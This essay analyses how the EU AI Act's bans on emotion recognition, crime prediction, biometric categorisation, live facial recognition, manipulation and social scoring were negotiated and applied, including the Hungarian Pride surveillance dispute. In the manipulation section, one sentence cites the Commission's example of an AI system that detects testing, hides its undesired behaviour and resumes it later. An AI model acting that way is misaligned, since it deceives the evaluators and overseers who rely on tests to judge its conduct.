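In *The Member States' Wish List*, Henning published a text that the Council presented during the last trilogue in December 2023. This intermediate version explains many of the differences between Parliament's text and the final one. It drew on earlier discussions with Parliament and the Commission, so the governments may not have written every phrase themselves, but it is the best available evidence of what they were willing to accept.

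**Emotion recognition.** The Council's text limited the ban to workplaces and education and added the exception for medical or safety reasons, and the final Act uses nearly the same words for both. Parliament therefore lost the parts of its ban that covered police and border authorities. In *Europe Advances Its AI Act* (Hendrix, 2023), Luca Bertuzzi, who was covering the talks for the news site Euractiv, said governments had resisted requirements for law enforcement throughout because they wanted police to be able to use these tools.

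The data protection authorities had suggested something similar to the medical exception in 2021, so it was hardly a defeat for supporters of the ban. The case for the safety exception is less clear. Bertuzzi's example was a system that keeps drivers from falling asleep. Biometric Update's *EU issues guidelines clarifying banned AI uses* explains that the Commission's 2025 guidelines treat tiredness as a physical state, not an emotion. Such a system would therefore have been legal without the exception.

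Parliament did win one point, which was that the final ban on emotion recognition at work and in education covers sellers as well as users. The Council's text would have banned only its use, so a company could still have sold software for that purpose.

In *What's not in the EU AI Act deal*, Access Now says that it and other campaign groups asked for a full ban throughout the negotiations. La Quadrature du Net warns in *EU AI Act will fail commitment to ban biometric mass surveillance* that police may still use AI to guess whether someone is telling the truth. García Majado points out that the imbalance of power is greater in policing and migration than at work or in education.

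**Crime prediction.** Here the two sides were furthest apart. The Council's text would have banned police from placing someone under criminal investigation only if all of these conditions applied:

- The decision rested solely on an AI system's prediction.
- There was no reasonable suspicion based on objective and verifiable facts.
- No human had meaningfully assessed the prediction.

A police force could have complied with this rule by having an officer properly review each prediction before opening an investigation. It could also have scored any number of people, provided it did not investigate them on the basis of their scores. Fair Trials said an earlier Council compromise would not have prohibited any of the discriminatory systems in use in Europe.

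The final ban applies to the prediction itself and also covers companies that supply the software, but it keeps two pieces of the Council's wording. "Solely" had described the decision to investigate and now describes the information behind the score. The phrase "objective and verifiable facts" now appears in an exception for systems that help humans assess whether a person was involved in a crime, if such facts already link the person to it.

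Suppose a police force scores a man's risk of committing burglary from his age, address and employment history. Parliament's text and the final Act both ban this, but the Council's text would have allowed it unless the force investigated him solely because of the score. If the force also used his past convictions, Parliament's text would still ban the score because it covers predictions from "past criminal behaviour". Under the final Act, the police could argue that they no longer rely solely on profiling, and the system would probably be high-risk rather than banned.

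Parliament also lost its ban on predictions based on location. García Majado finds this kind of retreat unsurprising because several member states already used predictive policing tools.

Parliament's ban covered administrative as well as criminal offences, but the final ban covers only criminal ones. This two-word deletion got less notice but may have mattered as much. Many countries treat minor benefit or tax fraud as an administrative offence, so Parliament's version might have banned some of the fraud detection systems that the Act now classes as high-risk.

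The ban on **face scraping** changed least. The Council's text copied Parliament's wording and added only a bracketed reference to data protection law. The final version omits that reference. Bertuzzi did not count this ban among the controversial ones.

Members of Parliament had therefore chosen the word "untargeted" themselves, probably with Clearview in mind, and not as a concession to governments or companies. They also limited the ban to facial images. Parliament's press release of May 2023 referred more broadly to scraping "biometric data", but the text that Parliament adopted a month later does not cover a company that collects voice recordings to identify speakers.

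Technology companies and governments both objected to the ban on biometric categorisation, for different reasons. Parliament's version covered all "sensitive or protected" traits, which Parliament said included gender and citizenship status. DOT Europe, an association of internet companies, argued in its *Open Letter AI Act Trilogues* (2023) that bans designed with police in mind would also affect harmless products, such as software that overlays digital images on the real world. Spain, which chaired the Council's meetings at the time, had decided to reopen the question, and DOT Europe welcomed this.

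On 30 November 2023, a week before the last trilogue, several industry associations issued a joint statement (AFNUM's *Joint Industry Statement Biometrics*, 2023). DOT Europe's *Joint Statement on Biometric Categorization in the EU AI Act* (2023) introduces it with a plea not to neglect the subject for the sake of speed. The associations objected to banning a whole technology instead of particular applications, and complained that the Act's approach to sensitive data did not match the GDPR's. They also acknowledged "important risks" in categorising people by political opinions, religious beliefs and sexual orientation.

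The governments' main concern was police work. Their December text contained a closed list of traits but allowed police to infer a trait if it had a direct link with a specific crime or threat. The drafters gave religiously and politically motivated crimes as examples. Police looking for a violent extremist could therefore have used software to sort people by presumed religion, which is close to what the ban was meant to prevent.

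Parliament removed that exception but accepted the closed list, which omits gender and citizenship. The final ban also does not cover the "categorizing of biometric data in the area of law enforcement". Bertuzzi mentioned no police exception when he described the deal the day after the talks ended. Liberties, a civil liberties organisation, reads this wording as leaving police free to categorise people by their biometric data, though how much it permits is debatable.

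Companies also got a concession in the Act's definition of biometric categorisation, which leaves out features that are ancillary to another commercial service and strictly necessary for technical reasons. Legislators gave the example of filters that let people alter their pictures on social networks, the kind of product DOT Europe had worried about.

### What the lobbying records show

Companies lobbied hard on the Act as a whole. PYMNTS reported that Corporate Europe Observatory, which tracks business lobbying in Brussels, counted at least 565 meetings between members of Parliament and business interests. The group's *Big Tech lobbying should not derail the AI Act* (2023) says that 86% of senior Commission officials' meetings on AI in 2023 were with industry.

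These counts are weak evidence about lobbying on the bans. Corporate Europe Observatory's *The lobbying ghost in the machine* (2023) describes general-purpose AI as the subject of the fiercest campaign, so a company that had 20 meetings about its language model may never have mentioned emotion recognition.

Position papers are better evidence of what companies wanted from Article 5. In October 2023, DIGITALEUROPE (2023), the lobby group that had helped remove the red lines from the ethics guidelines, asked for "targeted" bans on social scoring, biometric identification and emotion recognition that would permit "controlled high-risk applications". It did not ask legislators to drop these bans. According to Biometric Update's *AI Act exemptions, cut outs and broad mandates top issues*, the group also warned that a broad ban on biometric categorisation and identification could outlaw useful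 work, including investigations of child sexual abuse.

The final bans are more targeted than Parliament's. But DIGITALEUROPE and the governments wanted many of the same changes, and the governments took part in the negotiations. Bertuzzi thought the reputation of big technology companies had become so bad that their opposition to a measure tended to unite politicians behind it. He considered national governments the bigger lobbyists in Brussels.

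The evidence on governments is stronger because it includes records of the negotiations. Investigate Europe's *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation* cites internal documents, obtained by its reporters, that show member states successfully pushing for more freedom for police and border authorities. Biometric Update's *All eyes on AI Act exemptions* says that Italy, Hungary, Romania, Sweden, the Czech Republic, Lithuania, Finland and Bulgaria supported France. Much of that campaign concerned live facial recognition and national security, but the Council's December text shows that governments also wanted looser rules on crime prediction and biometric categorisation.

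Police officials also worked on the law directly. According to Statewatch's *EU's secretive security AI plans need critical democratic scrutiny, says new report*, the European Clearing Board, a body of police officials from the member states, worked extensively to weaken the Act's safeguards. Police forces have claimed credit for many of the exemptions, but these claims may overstate their influence. Officials like to show their superiors that they achieved something, and interior ministries might have demanded the same exemptions anyway.

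| Who | What they asked for | Matching result | Evidence that they caused it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection authorities and campaigners | Bans on emotion recognition, crime prediction and biometric categorisation | Narrower versions of all three | Moderate: they asked before Parliament acted, but many members already agreed |
| Technology associations | Targeted bans; protection for harmless biometric products | A closed list of traits; an exclusion for ancillary features | Weak: governments also wanted a narrower ban |
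| National governments | Freedom for police and border authorities | No ban on emotion recognition in either field; crime prediction mostly high-risk | Strong: leaked texts and internal documents |
| Police bodies | Weaker safeguards for police | Several exemptions | Moderate: their own claims and Statewatch's research |

### The trilogue of December 2023

The last trilogue began on Wednesday 6 December 2023 and ended late on Friday night. Bertuzzi counted about 36 hours of talks over the three days. *EU Lawmakers Clinch Deal on Landmark Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, published by the American privacy organisation EPIC, identifies the exceptions for police and national security and the rules for general-purpose models as two issues that had held up negotiations in the previous month.

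Negotiators settled the dispute over models in their first sitting, according to Henning, so the bans and police exceptions became the main obstacle. Agence Europe's *After more than 32 hours of discussions* reported on the Friday that negotiators still had not agreed on the bans after 32 hours.

Parliament's team was divided over the Council's text. Henning, drawing partly on Euractiv's reporting, writes that Tudorache seems to have supported it for a while, as did Iratxe García Pérez, the Spanish leader of the Social Democrats in Parliament. García Pérez's party governed Spain and would have wanted the Spanish presidency to end with a success. Benifei, also a Social Democrat, opposed the text. Parliament's negotiators eventually agreed on a list of counter-demands with more bans.

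The governments then conceded several points. They dropped the crime-related exception to the ban on biometric categorisation, though different wording restored some room for police. They also accepted that the ban on crime prediction would apply before an investigation began, and that companies could not sell systems for most of the banned purposes.

Parliament conceded more on policing:

- It accepted exceptions to the ban on live facial recognition.
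- It dropped its proposed bans on emotion recognition by police and border authorities and on crime predictions about places.
- It agreed to treat facial recognition on recorded footage as high-risk, with conditions, instead of banning it unless a judge had authorised the search.
- It accepted the national security exemption.
- It let countries release police and border authorities from the rule that two people must confirm an identification.
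- It allowed police and migration authorities to register their high-risk systems in a part of the EU database that the public cannot see.

*Landmark AI Deal*, from the American think tank CEPA, describes the outcome as an exchange in which Parliament got its bans and "in return" accepted exemptions for the military and police. This is plausible, but the military exemption was a small concession because the Commission had already proposed it. The national security exemption was a real concession. In Statewatch's *EU civil society calls for rights to be prioritised*, a coalition of campaigners had urged negotiators to reject it. Bertuzzi considered the exemption broader than the one in the EU treaties, and pointed out that national courts could apply it themselves.

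The evidence supports a loose bargain, in which each side judged the package of bans and exemptions as a whole. None of the published accounts records anyone offering a particular ban in exchange for a particular exemption. Negotiators also did not trade all of these exemptions for bans in the final hours. The Council's text marks the waiver of the two-person check as a draft agreement, which suggests that they had provisionally settled it by then.

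Parliament made concessions outside policing too. It wanted to class the recommendation systems of large social media platforms as high-risk, but negotiators left them out because the Digital Services Act already covered them. There is no sign that Parliament accepted weaker bans in exchange for stricter rules on general-purpose models. Such a trade would have been harder because negotiators reached the main compromise on models first.

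Both sides had reason to settle before the European elections in June 2024, since a failed deal would have left the law to a new Parliament. That pressure probably helped the governments more than Parliament on the details, because negotiators announced a political agreement before they had agreed on the wording of every article. Bertuzzi expected at least another four weeks of technical work, during which some political questions could reopen.

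### Whether bans passed only where nobody powerful objected

One explanation for the final list is that bans succeeded where no strong European company or government defended the practice. This explanation can easily become circular, because one can always suppose that someone powerful protected any practice that escaped a ban. The table therefore relies on known objections that governments and companies made before the deal.

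| Practice | Who defended it before the deal | Result | Does it fit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted face scraping | No prominent European defender | Ban | Yes |
| Emotion recognition by police and at borders | Governments | High-risk | Yes |
| Broad crime prediction, including by place | Governments and police | Mostly no ban | Yes |
| Emotion recognition at work and in education | DIGITALEUROPE, which wanted a targeted ban | Ban with exceptions | Partly |
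| Inferring religion or politics from biometrics | Governments, for police work | Ban, with some room for police | Partly |
| Social scoring by companies | DIGITALEUROPE, which wanted a targeted ban | Ban on disproportionate or unrelated treatment | Partly |
| Emotion recognition on customers | Hardly tested, as Parliament did not propose a ban | High-risk | No |
| Live facial recognition by police | Governments, strongly | Ban with exceptions | No |

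The explanation fits face scraping best. The best-known company doing it was American, several European authorities had already fined that company, and the ban still let police build databases of suspects in the usual way. The explanation also fits most police uses, which governments protected one after another.

This explanation fits employers less well. They are among the best organised interests in Europe, yet legislators banned emotion recognition at work. Perhaps few employers relied on it and so had little to lose, whereas a ban on software for ranking job applicants would have met far more resistance. The safety exception also preserved one of the uses that employers could most easily justify.

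The governments themselves proposed extending the social scoring ban to private companies, even though banks and insurers routinely score people. The ban's conditions make this less surprising. A bank that uses a customer's payment history to decide on a loan is using relevant data for a related purpose, so the ban need not affect it. Legislators could therefore ban social scoring in general terms without threatening most businesses that do something similar.

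Emotion recognition on customers contradicts the explanation more directly. Shops and call centres could keep using it without a major fight because Parliament's own ban covered only workplaces, education, police and borders. A practice can therefore avoid a ban simply because no institution with a vote proposes one. Campaigners also demanded a ban on AI that assesses the risk posed by individual migrants. Governments would almost certainly have fought that ban if Parliament had put it in Article 5, but Parliament never did.

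Live facial recognition is the hardest case to explain, because governments defended it more strongly than almost anything else on the list, yet the Act bans police from using it, with exceptions. The ban was already in the Commission's proposal, so governments would have had to persuade Parliament to delete it, and Parliament wanted to make it absolute. Widening the exceptions was more realistic and would still let police carry out many of the searches they cared about.

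## Facial recognition in public spaces

Unlike the other bans in Article 5, the ban on live facial recognition includes a procedure for lawful use. Police may identify people in public in real time if their country has passed a law allowing it, the search serves one of the listed purposes, and a judge or independent authority approves. The Commission proposed most of this design in 2021, and it stayed in the final law despite Parliament's attempt to delete the exceptions.

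### The 2020 consultation

The European Commission had dropped the idea of a moratorium on facial recognition before it published its White Paper in February 2020. The idea no longer appeared in a draft of 21 January that Agence Europe saw. The Commission asked about facial recognition in its public consultation on the White Paper and reported the answers in its impact assessment.

| Position on remote biometric identification in public spaces | Share of respondents |
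|---|---|
| Ban it in general | 28% |
| Adopt EU guidelines or a law before anyone may use it | 29.2% |
| Allow it only in certain cases and under conditions | 15% |
| Add further requirements to those conditions | 4.5% |
| No further rules needed | 6.2% |

Among individual citizens, 55.4% wanted a ban. Civil society organisations were more divided, with 29.5% wanting a ban and 36.2% wanting EU rules in place before the technology was used. Requiring EU rules first was also the most common answer among academics (39%). Businesses were slightly more permissive than the other groups. The largest share had no opinion (30.2%), while 23.7% would have allowed the technology in certain cases and 22.4% wanted EU rules first.

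People choose whether to answer a consultation, so these figures do not measure public opinion. A mix of respondents with more citizens and fewer companies would have raised the share supporting a ban. The clearest result is that few respondents were content with existing law.

The Commission's officials rejected a total ban on facial recognition in public spaces because it would rule out emergency searches. They also rejected the ordinary high-risk rules because those would not prevent abuse. Their proposal was close to the most popular answer in the consultation, which was that EU rules had to be in place before anyone used the cameras.

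### The campaign for a full ban

EDRi and other groups started a campaign called Reclaim Your Face in October 2020. It included a European citizens' initiative, a petition that obliges the Commission to respond if a million people sign it. The Commission registered the petition, but it fell far short of that number.

The campaign had more success with institutions. In their joint opinion of June 2021, the EU's data protection bodies called for a general ban on using AI to recognise people in public by their faces, gait, voices or other features, whoever did it and for whatever purpose. They gave three objections to the Commission's version:

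- A system can identify thousands of people within a few hours, so a delay does little to protect them. Searching recordings of a political protest could deter people from protesting just as live cameras could.
- A private security firm that identifies passers-by intrudes on them as much as the police do.
- There will almost always be enough suspects at large to justify running the cameras continuously.

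In *AI Regulation*, the French digital rights group La Quadrature du Net called the ban a sham that in effect authorised facial recognition. It said that the security industry had long wanted the distinction between live and recorded images, and that it would reassure police forces, especially in France, that were already searching recordings on a large scale.

*Regulatory divergences in the draft AI act* (Georgieva, Timan and Hoekstra, 2022), a study for Parliament, also raised the objection about private firms. It pointed out that shops and banks were increasingly using recognition cameras at their entrances, and that the Commission's ban would not affect them. It argued that private companies could have as much power over an individual as public authorities do. The Commission had an answer, since the GDPR already restricts companies' use of biometric data. But the GDPR does not cover the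 police, whose data protection rules come from a separate directive that each country turns into national law.

A cross-party group of 40 members of Parliament also asked for an outright ban in public places, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU AI Act*. In June 2023, Parliament adopted a ban that was no longer limited to the police, so it would have covered shops and stadiums too. The centre-right European People's Party, the largest group, tried to put back exceptions for purposes such as finding missing children and preventing terrorist attacks, but the majority voted them down.

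By November, Parliament was seriously considering allowing police limited use of live biometric identification in exchange for concessions elsewhere in the law, according to Biometric Update's *EU considers some remote biometric identification in a trade-off for prohibitions*.

### What the governments asked for

The governments based their case on the emergencies that the European People's Party had named. If a child has been kidnapped or a terrorist is on the way to a crowded station, cameras can check far more faces than officers can. A total ban would forbid this even when a judge thought it necessary. Supporters of the ban had no easy reply to such cases, so they mostly argued that the infrastructure was the danger, because a network of cameras that can find a kidnapped child can also find anyone else.

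Leaked records show that governments asked for much more than emergency searches. Investigate Europe analysed over 100 documents from meetings of the member states' ambassadors and published its findings in January 2025. On 18 November 2022, the French ambassador said that the exclusion of security and defence from the law "must be maintained at all costs". France wanted the exclusion to cover any authority acting for national security, not just the military.

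In late November 2023, France, Italy, Cyprus, Estonia, Latvia, Bulgaria and Hungary pushed for a longer list of crimes that would justify live identification. Greece wanted the same and demanded that the ban explicitly exclude prisons and border zones. Two weeks earlier, the French delegation had warned that companies might move to regions "where fundamental rights did not play a role" if the law did not permit wider use of the technologies.

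| Request | Final Act |
|---|---|
| France: exempt all authorities acting for national security | Exempts systems used exclusively for national security, whoever uses them |
| Seven governments and Greece: add more crimes | 16 types of crime, though several governments had wanted dozens more |
| Greece: exclude prisons and border zones | A recital says that "publicly accessible" spaces do not include prisons or border control |

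France got what it wanted on national security but not on the list of crimes. A source in Parliament told the reporters that the national security exemption "was one of the toughest" battles, "and we lost it". The minutes are good evidence of what governments wanted, but they don't prove that France's pressure decided the outcome, because many other governments took the same side.

The governments of France, Greece, Italy and Portugal had not replied to Investigate Europe's questions by the time it published. Investigate Europe links France's position to the AI video surveillance the country introduced for the 2024 Paris Olympics. However, the French Olympics law expressly ruled out facial recognition and allowed only software that detects events such as crowd surges or abandoned bags.

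### The conditions in the final Act

The ban applies only if a system identifies people remotely and in real time, in a publicly accessible space, for law enforcement. A space can be publicly accessible even if it is privately owned or people need a ticket to enter, so stations, shopping centres and stadiums count. Unlocking a phone with one's face is not remote identification. A shop that uses facial recognition to look for known thieves on its own behalf is also outside the ban, though its system is high-risk and must comply with the GDPR.

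"Real time" includes short delays, so police cannot avoid the ban by holding images back for a few minutes. The Commission suggests in its 2025 guidelines that identification no longer counts as "real time" once the person has probably left the place where the images were taken.

Police who want to use an exception must meet the following conditions, which the Future of Privacy Forum sets out in detail:

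1. The country must have a law that permits the use. The Act does not itself authorise any police force to do anything, and each government can adopt all of the exceptions, some or none.
2. The search must serve a listed purpose. Police may look for missing people and for victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation. They may try to prevent a specific and imminent threat to life or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack. They may also locate or identify a suspect in one of the 16 types of crime, provided that the maximum sentence in that country is at least four years.
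3. The force must assess the effects on fundamental rights before it deploys the system. The assessment covers how long and how often police will use the system, who will be affected, the risks to them, and the arrangements for human oversight.
4. It must register the system in an EU database. In urgent cases it may start first and register without undue delay, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5*, a law firm's copy of the text.
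5. A judge or an independent authority must approve each use in advance, and their decision is binding. The approval has to limit the area, the duration and the people sought.
6. In an emergency, police may start without approval but must request it within 24 hours. If the answer is no, they must stop at once and delete the data and results, as the European Commission's *Recital 35* explains.
7. Police may not take a decision that harms someone, such as an arrest, solely because the system reported a match.
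8. They must notify the national data protection authority and the authority that supervises AI systems of each use.

The list of crimes is a shortened version of the 32 offences in the EU's rules on the European arrest warrant, a procedure for handing over suspects between member states. According to SpringLex (2024), an online copy of the Act, the drafters shortened it because live identification is more likely to be useful for some of those offences than for others. The sentence threshold makes the exception uneven across Europe. The same offence can carry a maximum of five years in one country and three in another, and only the first could then use live identification to find a suspect.

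The rules for searching recorded footage are much looser.

| | Live identification | Searching recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Banned for police, with exceptions | High-risk |
| Crimes | 16 types, with a maximum sentence of at least four years | Any crime |
| Approval of a search for a suspect | A judge or independent authority, in advance; within 24 hours in emergencies | A judge or administrative authority, in advance or within 48 hours |
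| First identification of an unknown suspect | Approval needed | No approval needed if objective, verifiable facts link the person to the crime |
| In force | Since 2 February 2025 | From 2 December 2027 |

The Act will forbid police to use facial recognition for untargeted searches of recordings, meaning searches with no link to a crime, the threat of one or a specific missing person. But forces that already have the software may have until August 2030 to comply. EDRi's *How to fight Biometric Mass Surveillance after the AI Act* argues that police may use these systems only once their country has updated its laws to meet the Act's conditions. It also points out that governments may set stricter rules than the Act, for instance by banning all such searches of recordings or extending the limits to private companies.

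### A missing child at a station

Suppose a nine-year-old girl disappears at a main railway station at four in the afternoon. The police want to connect the station's cameras to facial recognition software and look for her until ten that evening.

Police may not use live facial recognition to search for a missing person, however urgent the case, unless national law allows it. If it does, the purpose is easy to justify because the search does not require suspicion of a crime. Police must also have completed a fundamental rights impact assessment beforehand. In an emergency, the Act lets them postpone registration and approval, but not the assessment, so a force that expects to use this exception has to prepare for it.

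Suppose police start a live facial recognition system at a station at half past four to find a missing girl, and send a judge their request for authorisation at the same time. The deadline for the request is 24 hours after they start. It should name the girl, the station and the hours of the search. The police may not add 500 people with unpaid fines to the watchlist while the cameras are running.

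If 60,000 people pass the cameras, the software scans 60,000 faces to find one. In the British test of 2023, software with 10,000 faces on its watchlist raised a false alert for about one passer-by in 6,000. That rate would produce ten false alerts here. With only the girl on the list, the software makes a ten-thousandth as many comparisons and should raise hardly any false alerts, although children are harder to recognise than adults. Limiting the search to a specific person therefore reduces mistakes as well as surveillance, but the software still scans travellers who object to being scanned.

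At six o'clock, the system reports a match on platform 9. An officer compares the image with the girl's photograph and sends a patrol. The image also shows a man holding her hand. The police may not use the live system to identify him, because the judge's approval covers only the girl. If they suspect a kidnapping, they can ask for a second approval, since kidnapping is on the list of crimes. They could also run his face from the recording through a police database, which falls under the looser rules. If the judge had refused the original request at five, the police would have had to switch the system off and delete its results, but could have kept the photograph her parents gave them.

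The Future of Privacy Forum notes that, under the Commission's guidelines, the ban would not apply in a country that treats searches for missing people as an administrative matter rather than as police work against crime. The GDPR would govern the search instead, and authorities could use the same cameras to look for the same child without the prior approval the Act requires.

### How countries have used the exceptions

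Passing a national law takes time, and governments differ in how much they want one. The German state of Hesse was among the first to act, changing its police law in December 2024. In July 2025 its police began using live facial recognition in the district around Frankfurt's main station to look for missing people, victims of kidnapping and trafficking, and people suspected of planning terrorist attacks. A judge has to order each search.

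Czech police used facial recognition cameras at Prague airport from 2018 until August 2025, when they switched them off because the country had no law that met the Act's conditions. This is probably the clearest case so far of the ban stopping an existing police practice in Europe.

The ban does not bind every member state equally. The Bundesnetzagentur explains that the rules on police use of biometrics are based on the EU's power over data protection, while most of the other bans are based on its power over the single market. Denmark has an opt-out from EU rules on policing and justice, so the ban on live identification by police does not bind it. Ireland has a similar opt-out but is partly bound because it participates in some EU police cooperation.

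The first serious conflict arose in Hungary. On 18 March 2025, six weeks after the ban took effect, the Hungarian parliament amended its laws on assemblies, facial recognition and infractions, which are offences too minor to count as crimes. The legal analysis *New biometric surveillance laws in Hungary violate the Charter of Fundamental Rights* explains that the changes effectively outlawed LGBTQI+ demonstrations, including the Budapest Pride march, and made taking part in a banned one an infraction. ECNL, a European organisation that defends civic freedoms, reports in *Hungary's new biometric surveillance laws violate the AI Act* (2025) that Viktor Orbán's government rushed the changes through in 24 hours without public debate.

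The amendments also let police use facial recognition to identify people who had committed infractions. EDRi's *The Commission must uphold the AI Act and fundamental freedoms in Hungary* gives jaywalking as an example of how minor these could be. The Act does not permit live identification for the purpose of fining marchers or jaywalkers, so the dispute was about whether the Hungarian system was live.

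EDRi argued that the AI Act banned Hungary's plan to use facial recognition for LGBTQ surveillance, because police could film people, identify them automatically and investigate them on the spot. Benifei, who co-led Parliament's work on the Act, agreed and told Euronews (2025) that Hungary would be "the first big test". A Commission spokesperson was more cautious, saying that legality would depend on whether police used real-time or retrospective recognition (Biometric Update, *Hungary called out for plan to use facial recognition for LGBTQ surveillance*). Benifei thought the plan would breach the GDPR either way.

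In June 2025, nearly 50 human and digital rights groups urged the Commission to act before the march. Three days before the march, AlgorithmWatch's *Biometric anti-queer hostility in Hungary* (2025) announced a petition for a full EU ban on facial recognition in public spaces. The timing favoured the Hungarian government because the AI Act's ban already applied, but penalties for breaking it did not start until August.

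Hungarian police banned the march, but it went ahead on 28 June, and the organisers estimated that 350,000 to 400,000 people took part. The police later announced that they would not take action against the participants. The size of the crowd may have influenced this decision more than the AI Act did, since fining several hundred thousand people would have been difficult even with facial recognition.

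Prosecutors charged Gergely Karácsony, the mayor of Budapest, with holding a banned assembly. They dropped the case after the EU's Court of Justice ruled on 21 April 2026 that Hungary's 2021 "child protection" law violated EU law. The ban on such assemblies refers to that law. The case before the Court dated from 2022, when the AI Act was still a draft, and did not concern facial recognition.

The next march, in June 2026, was legal under a new government led by Péter Magyar, although the assembly rules had not changed. In *A rendőrség feltehetőleg a kormányváltás miatt nem tiltotta meg a Budapest Pride-ot*, Szabolcs Hegyi of the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union told Czene (2026) that the police had given no reason for treating the two marches differently. Hegyi suspected that they had followed each government's wishes, and warned that a future government could use the same rules again. Kárpáti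 reported that month, in *Szabad a Pride, de érvényben maradtak a jogszabályok*, that the provisions allowing biometric surveillance also remained in force.

On 13 October 2026, the Hungarian parliament voted by 139 to 51 to reform the child protection law. According to Bayer's *Kurswechsel in Ungarn* (2026), human rights advocates welcomed the reform but still saw important gaps. The reform weakens the basis for banning Pride, but it does not by itself settle the future of facial recognition for minor offences, because that power comes from different laws and applies to jaywalkers as well as marchers.

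### A ban in name only or a workable limit

Statewatch, which monitors policing and civil liberties, writes of "supposed bans" whose exemptions leave police and migration authorities many options. The national security exemption best supports this view, because a government could try to avoid the judge, the rights assessment and the list of purposes by declaring a protest to be a national security matter.

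How far a government could use the national security exemption is disputed. Plixavra Vogiatzoglou, a researcher at the University of Amsterdam, told Investigate Europe that the EU's Court of Justice interprets national security exceptions very narrowly and expects governments to justify them. The Act also exempts only systems used exclusively for national security, so a police force that uses the same cameras to look for burglars should lose the exemption.

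Some lawyers worry about the exceptions. A contributor to Verfassungsblog, an academic law blog, argues that the word "targeted" is vague and could let police identify people who are not formally suspects. The exceptions already allow this for missing people and victims. It is more troubling when police are trying to prevent an attack, because they could then look for someone's friends or relatives.

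By contrast, the Future of Privacy Forum sees the ban's overlapping conditions, taken together, as a deliberate way to allow very little live identification, with outside bodies supervising what remains. Anton Ekker, a Dutch digital rights lawyer, also expects the exemptions to matter little in practice because national constitutions and other laws still protect people. Rosamunde van Brakel, who teaches the ethics of AI in Brussels, replies that supervisors usually step in only after a violation, and that the people affected are often in no position to complain.

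A comparison with Britain, which is outside the EU, suggests that the limits are real. London's police have scanned millions of faces against large watchlists of people wanted for many kinds of offence. No EU country bound by the ban could lawfully do the same, because each use needs its own approval, a listed purpose, and either a named target or a specific threat. Within the EU, Prague's police lost a system they had used for seven years.

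The ban covers only live identification, so it would not have applied if the Hungarian police had filmed the 2025 march and searched the recordings the next morning. Once the Act's rules on recorded footage take effect, they should make such a search illegal, because attending the march was an infraction and not a crime. Until then, marchers identified from a recording would have to rely on data protection law, which already applied when Hungary passed its amendments.

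## How wording and enforcement set the reach of a ban

The AI Act's ban on manipulation covers a company that uses AI to deceive its customers only if the deception seriously impairs people's decisions and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Each condition narrows the ban, and an authority that wants to impose a fine has to show that all of them are met.

### Manipulation in 2021 and in the final text

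Legislators widened the manipulation ban that the Commission proposed in 2021 in some places and narrowed it in others. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius reproduce the proposed text, and the Commission reprints the final version in its 2025 guidelines.

| Element | 2021 proposal | Final Act | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technique | Subliminal | Subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive | Wider |
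| Intent | "In order to" distort behaviour | "With the objective, or the effect" of distorting it | Wider |
| Effect on the decision | Material distortion of behaviour | The same, plus an appreciable loss of the ability to make an informed decision | Narrower |
| Type of harm | Physical or psychological | Also financial | Wider |
| Severity of harm | No threshold | Significant | Narrower |
| Who suffers the harm | The person or someone else | Also groups of people | Wider |

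The companion ban on exploiting vulnerabilities changed in similar ways, but it does not require that people lose the ability to make an informed decision. The Commission says this is because children and other vulnerable people are already less able to make such decisions.

Suppose a budgeting app earns commission on loans, and its chatbot falsely tells users that a good offer expires at midnight. The 2021 text would not have covered this. Under the final text, the lie is a deceptive technique, so whether the ban applies depends on the other conditions. If users borrow 200 euros a week earlier than planned, the harm is probably not significant. If they take on loans of 20,000 euros that they cannot repay, the ban probably applies, unless they would have taken the same loans anyway.

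The ban on manipulative AI can apply even if the company did not intend its system to manipulate anyone. The European Commission reads "purposefully manipulative" as covering a system that learned manipulation from its training data, or because manipulation earned it better feedback. One of the Commission's examples of deception is a system that detects when it is being tested, stops its undesired behaviour and resumes it afterwards. Such a system may be illegal if significant harm is reasonably likely. A chatbot that merely gets facts wrong is usually outside the ban if the company has warned users, built in safeguards and kept the system out of sensitive areas such as health and elections.

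Whether a system falls under the ban on manipulation depends partly on the company's safeguards, although the Commission describes all the banned practices as violating rights by their inherent nature. In deciding whether harm was reasonably likely, authorities should ask whether the company could have foreseen it and whether it took suitable steps to prevent it. The Commission also considers benefits, and would allow a therapeutic chatbot to use subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking because the health benefit outweighs the temporary discomfort. In practice, the ban works much like a rule for high-risk systems, except that a company that misjudges the risk faces a much larger fine.

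### Social scoring

The 2021 proposal would have banned public authorities from using AI to score people's "trustworthiness" if the score led to certain kinds of bad treatment. The final ban also covers companies and no longer mentions trustworthiness. It can apply to any score based on people's behaviour or personal characteristics over time, if the score leads to disproportionate treatment or to bad treatment in an unrelated context.

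The European Commission interprets several of these terms broadly. Bad treatment need not cause any damage, so singling someone out for an extra fraud inspection can be enough. Rewards can also count, because they leave everyone else worse off by comparison. The score must play a "sufficiently important role" in a decision, but it need not be the only reason. Passenger ratings of a driver are outside the ban if the platform only adds up the passengers' own scores.

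Most cases depend on whether the data are relevant and the consequences proportionate. A city that withdraws benefits from residents because they volunteer too little or return library books late would break the ban. Ordinary credit scoring does not break it if the lender follows consumer credit law. The Commission gives considerable weight to laws that specify which data an organisation may use for a particular purpose. National governments can therefore affect the ban's reach in their own countries, although their laws must comply with EU law.

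### Which early objections the final text answers

Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius warned in 2021 that the bans on manipulation might have little practical impact, because few vendors would admit that they intended to manipulate anyone. They noted that companies already sold spyware as child trackers. The words "or the effect" largely resolve this problem, because they allow the ban to apply without proof of intent.

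They also argued that vendors could avoid the ban by selling a general-purpose system that customers then reconfigured. The final Act addresses this less completely. The European Commission expects providers to build in safeguards, prohibit banned uses in their contracts and act on misuse they learn about. But it does not expect them to monitor everything their customers do, so a provider may have done enough even if a customer misuses the system without its knowledge.

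Another objection was that harm can accumulate even when no single event is serious. An app might keep a teenager awake slightly longer each night. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius compared this with domestic abuse law, which increasingly looks at patterns of control and not just at separate assaults. The Commission now lists cumulative effects among the factors that make harm significant, so an authority could consider the total sleep lost over a year.

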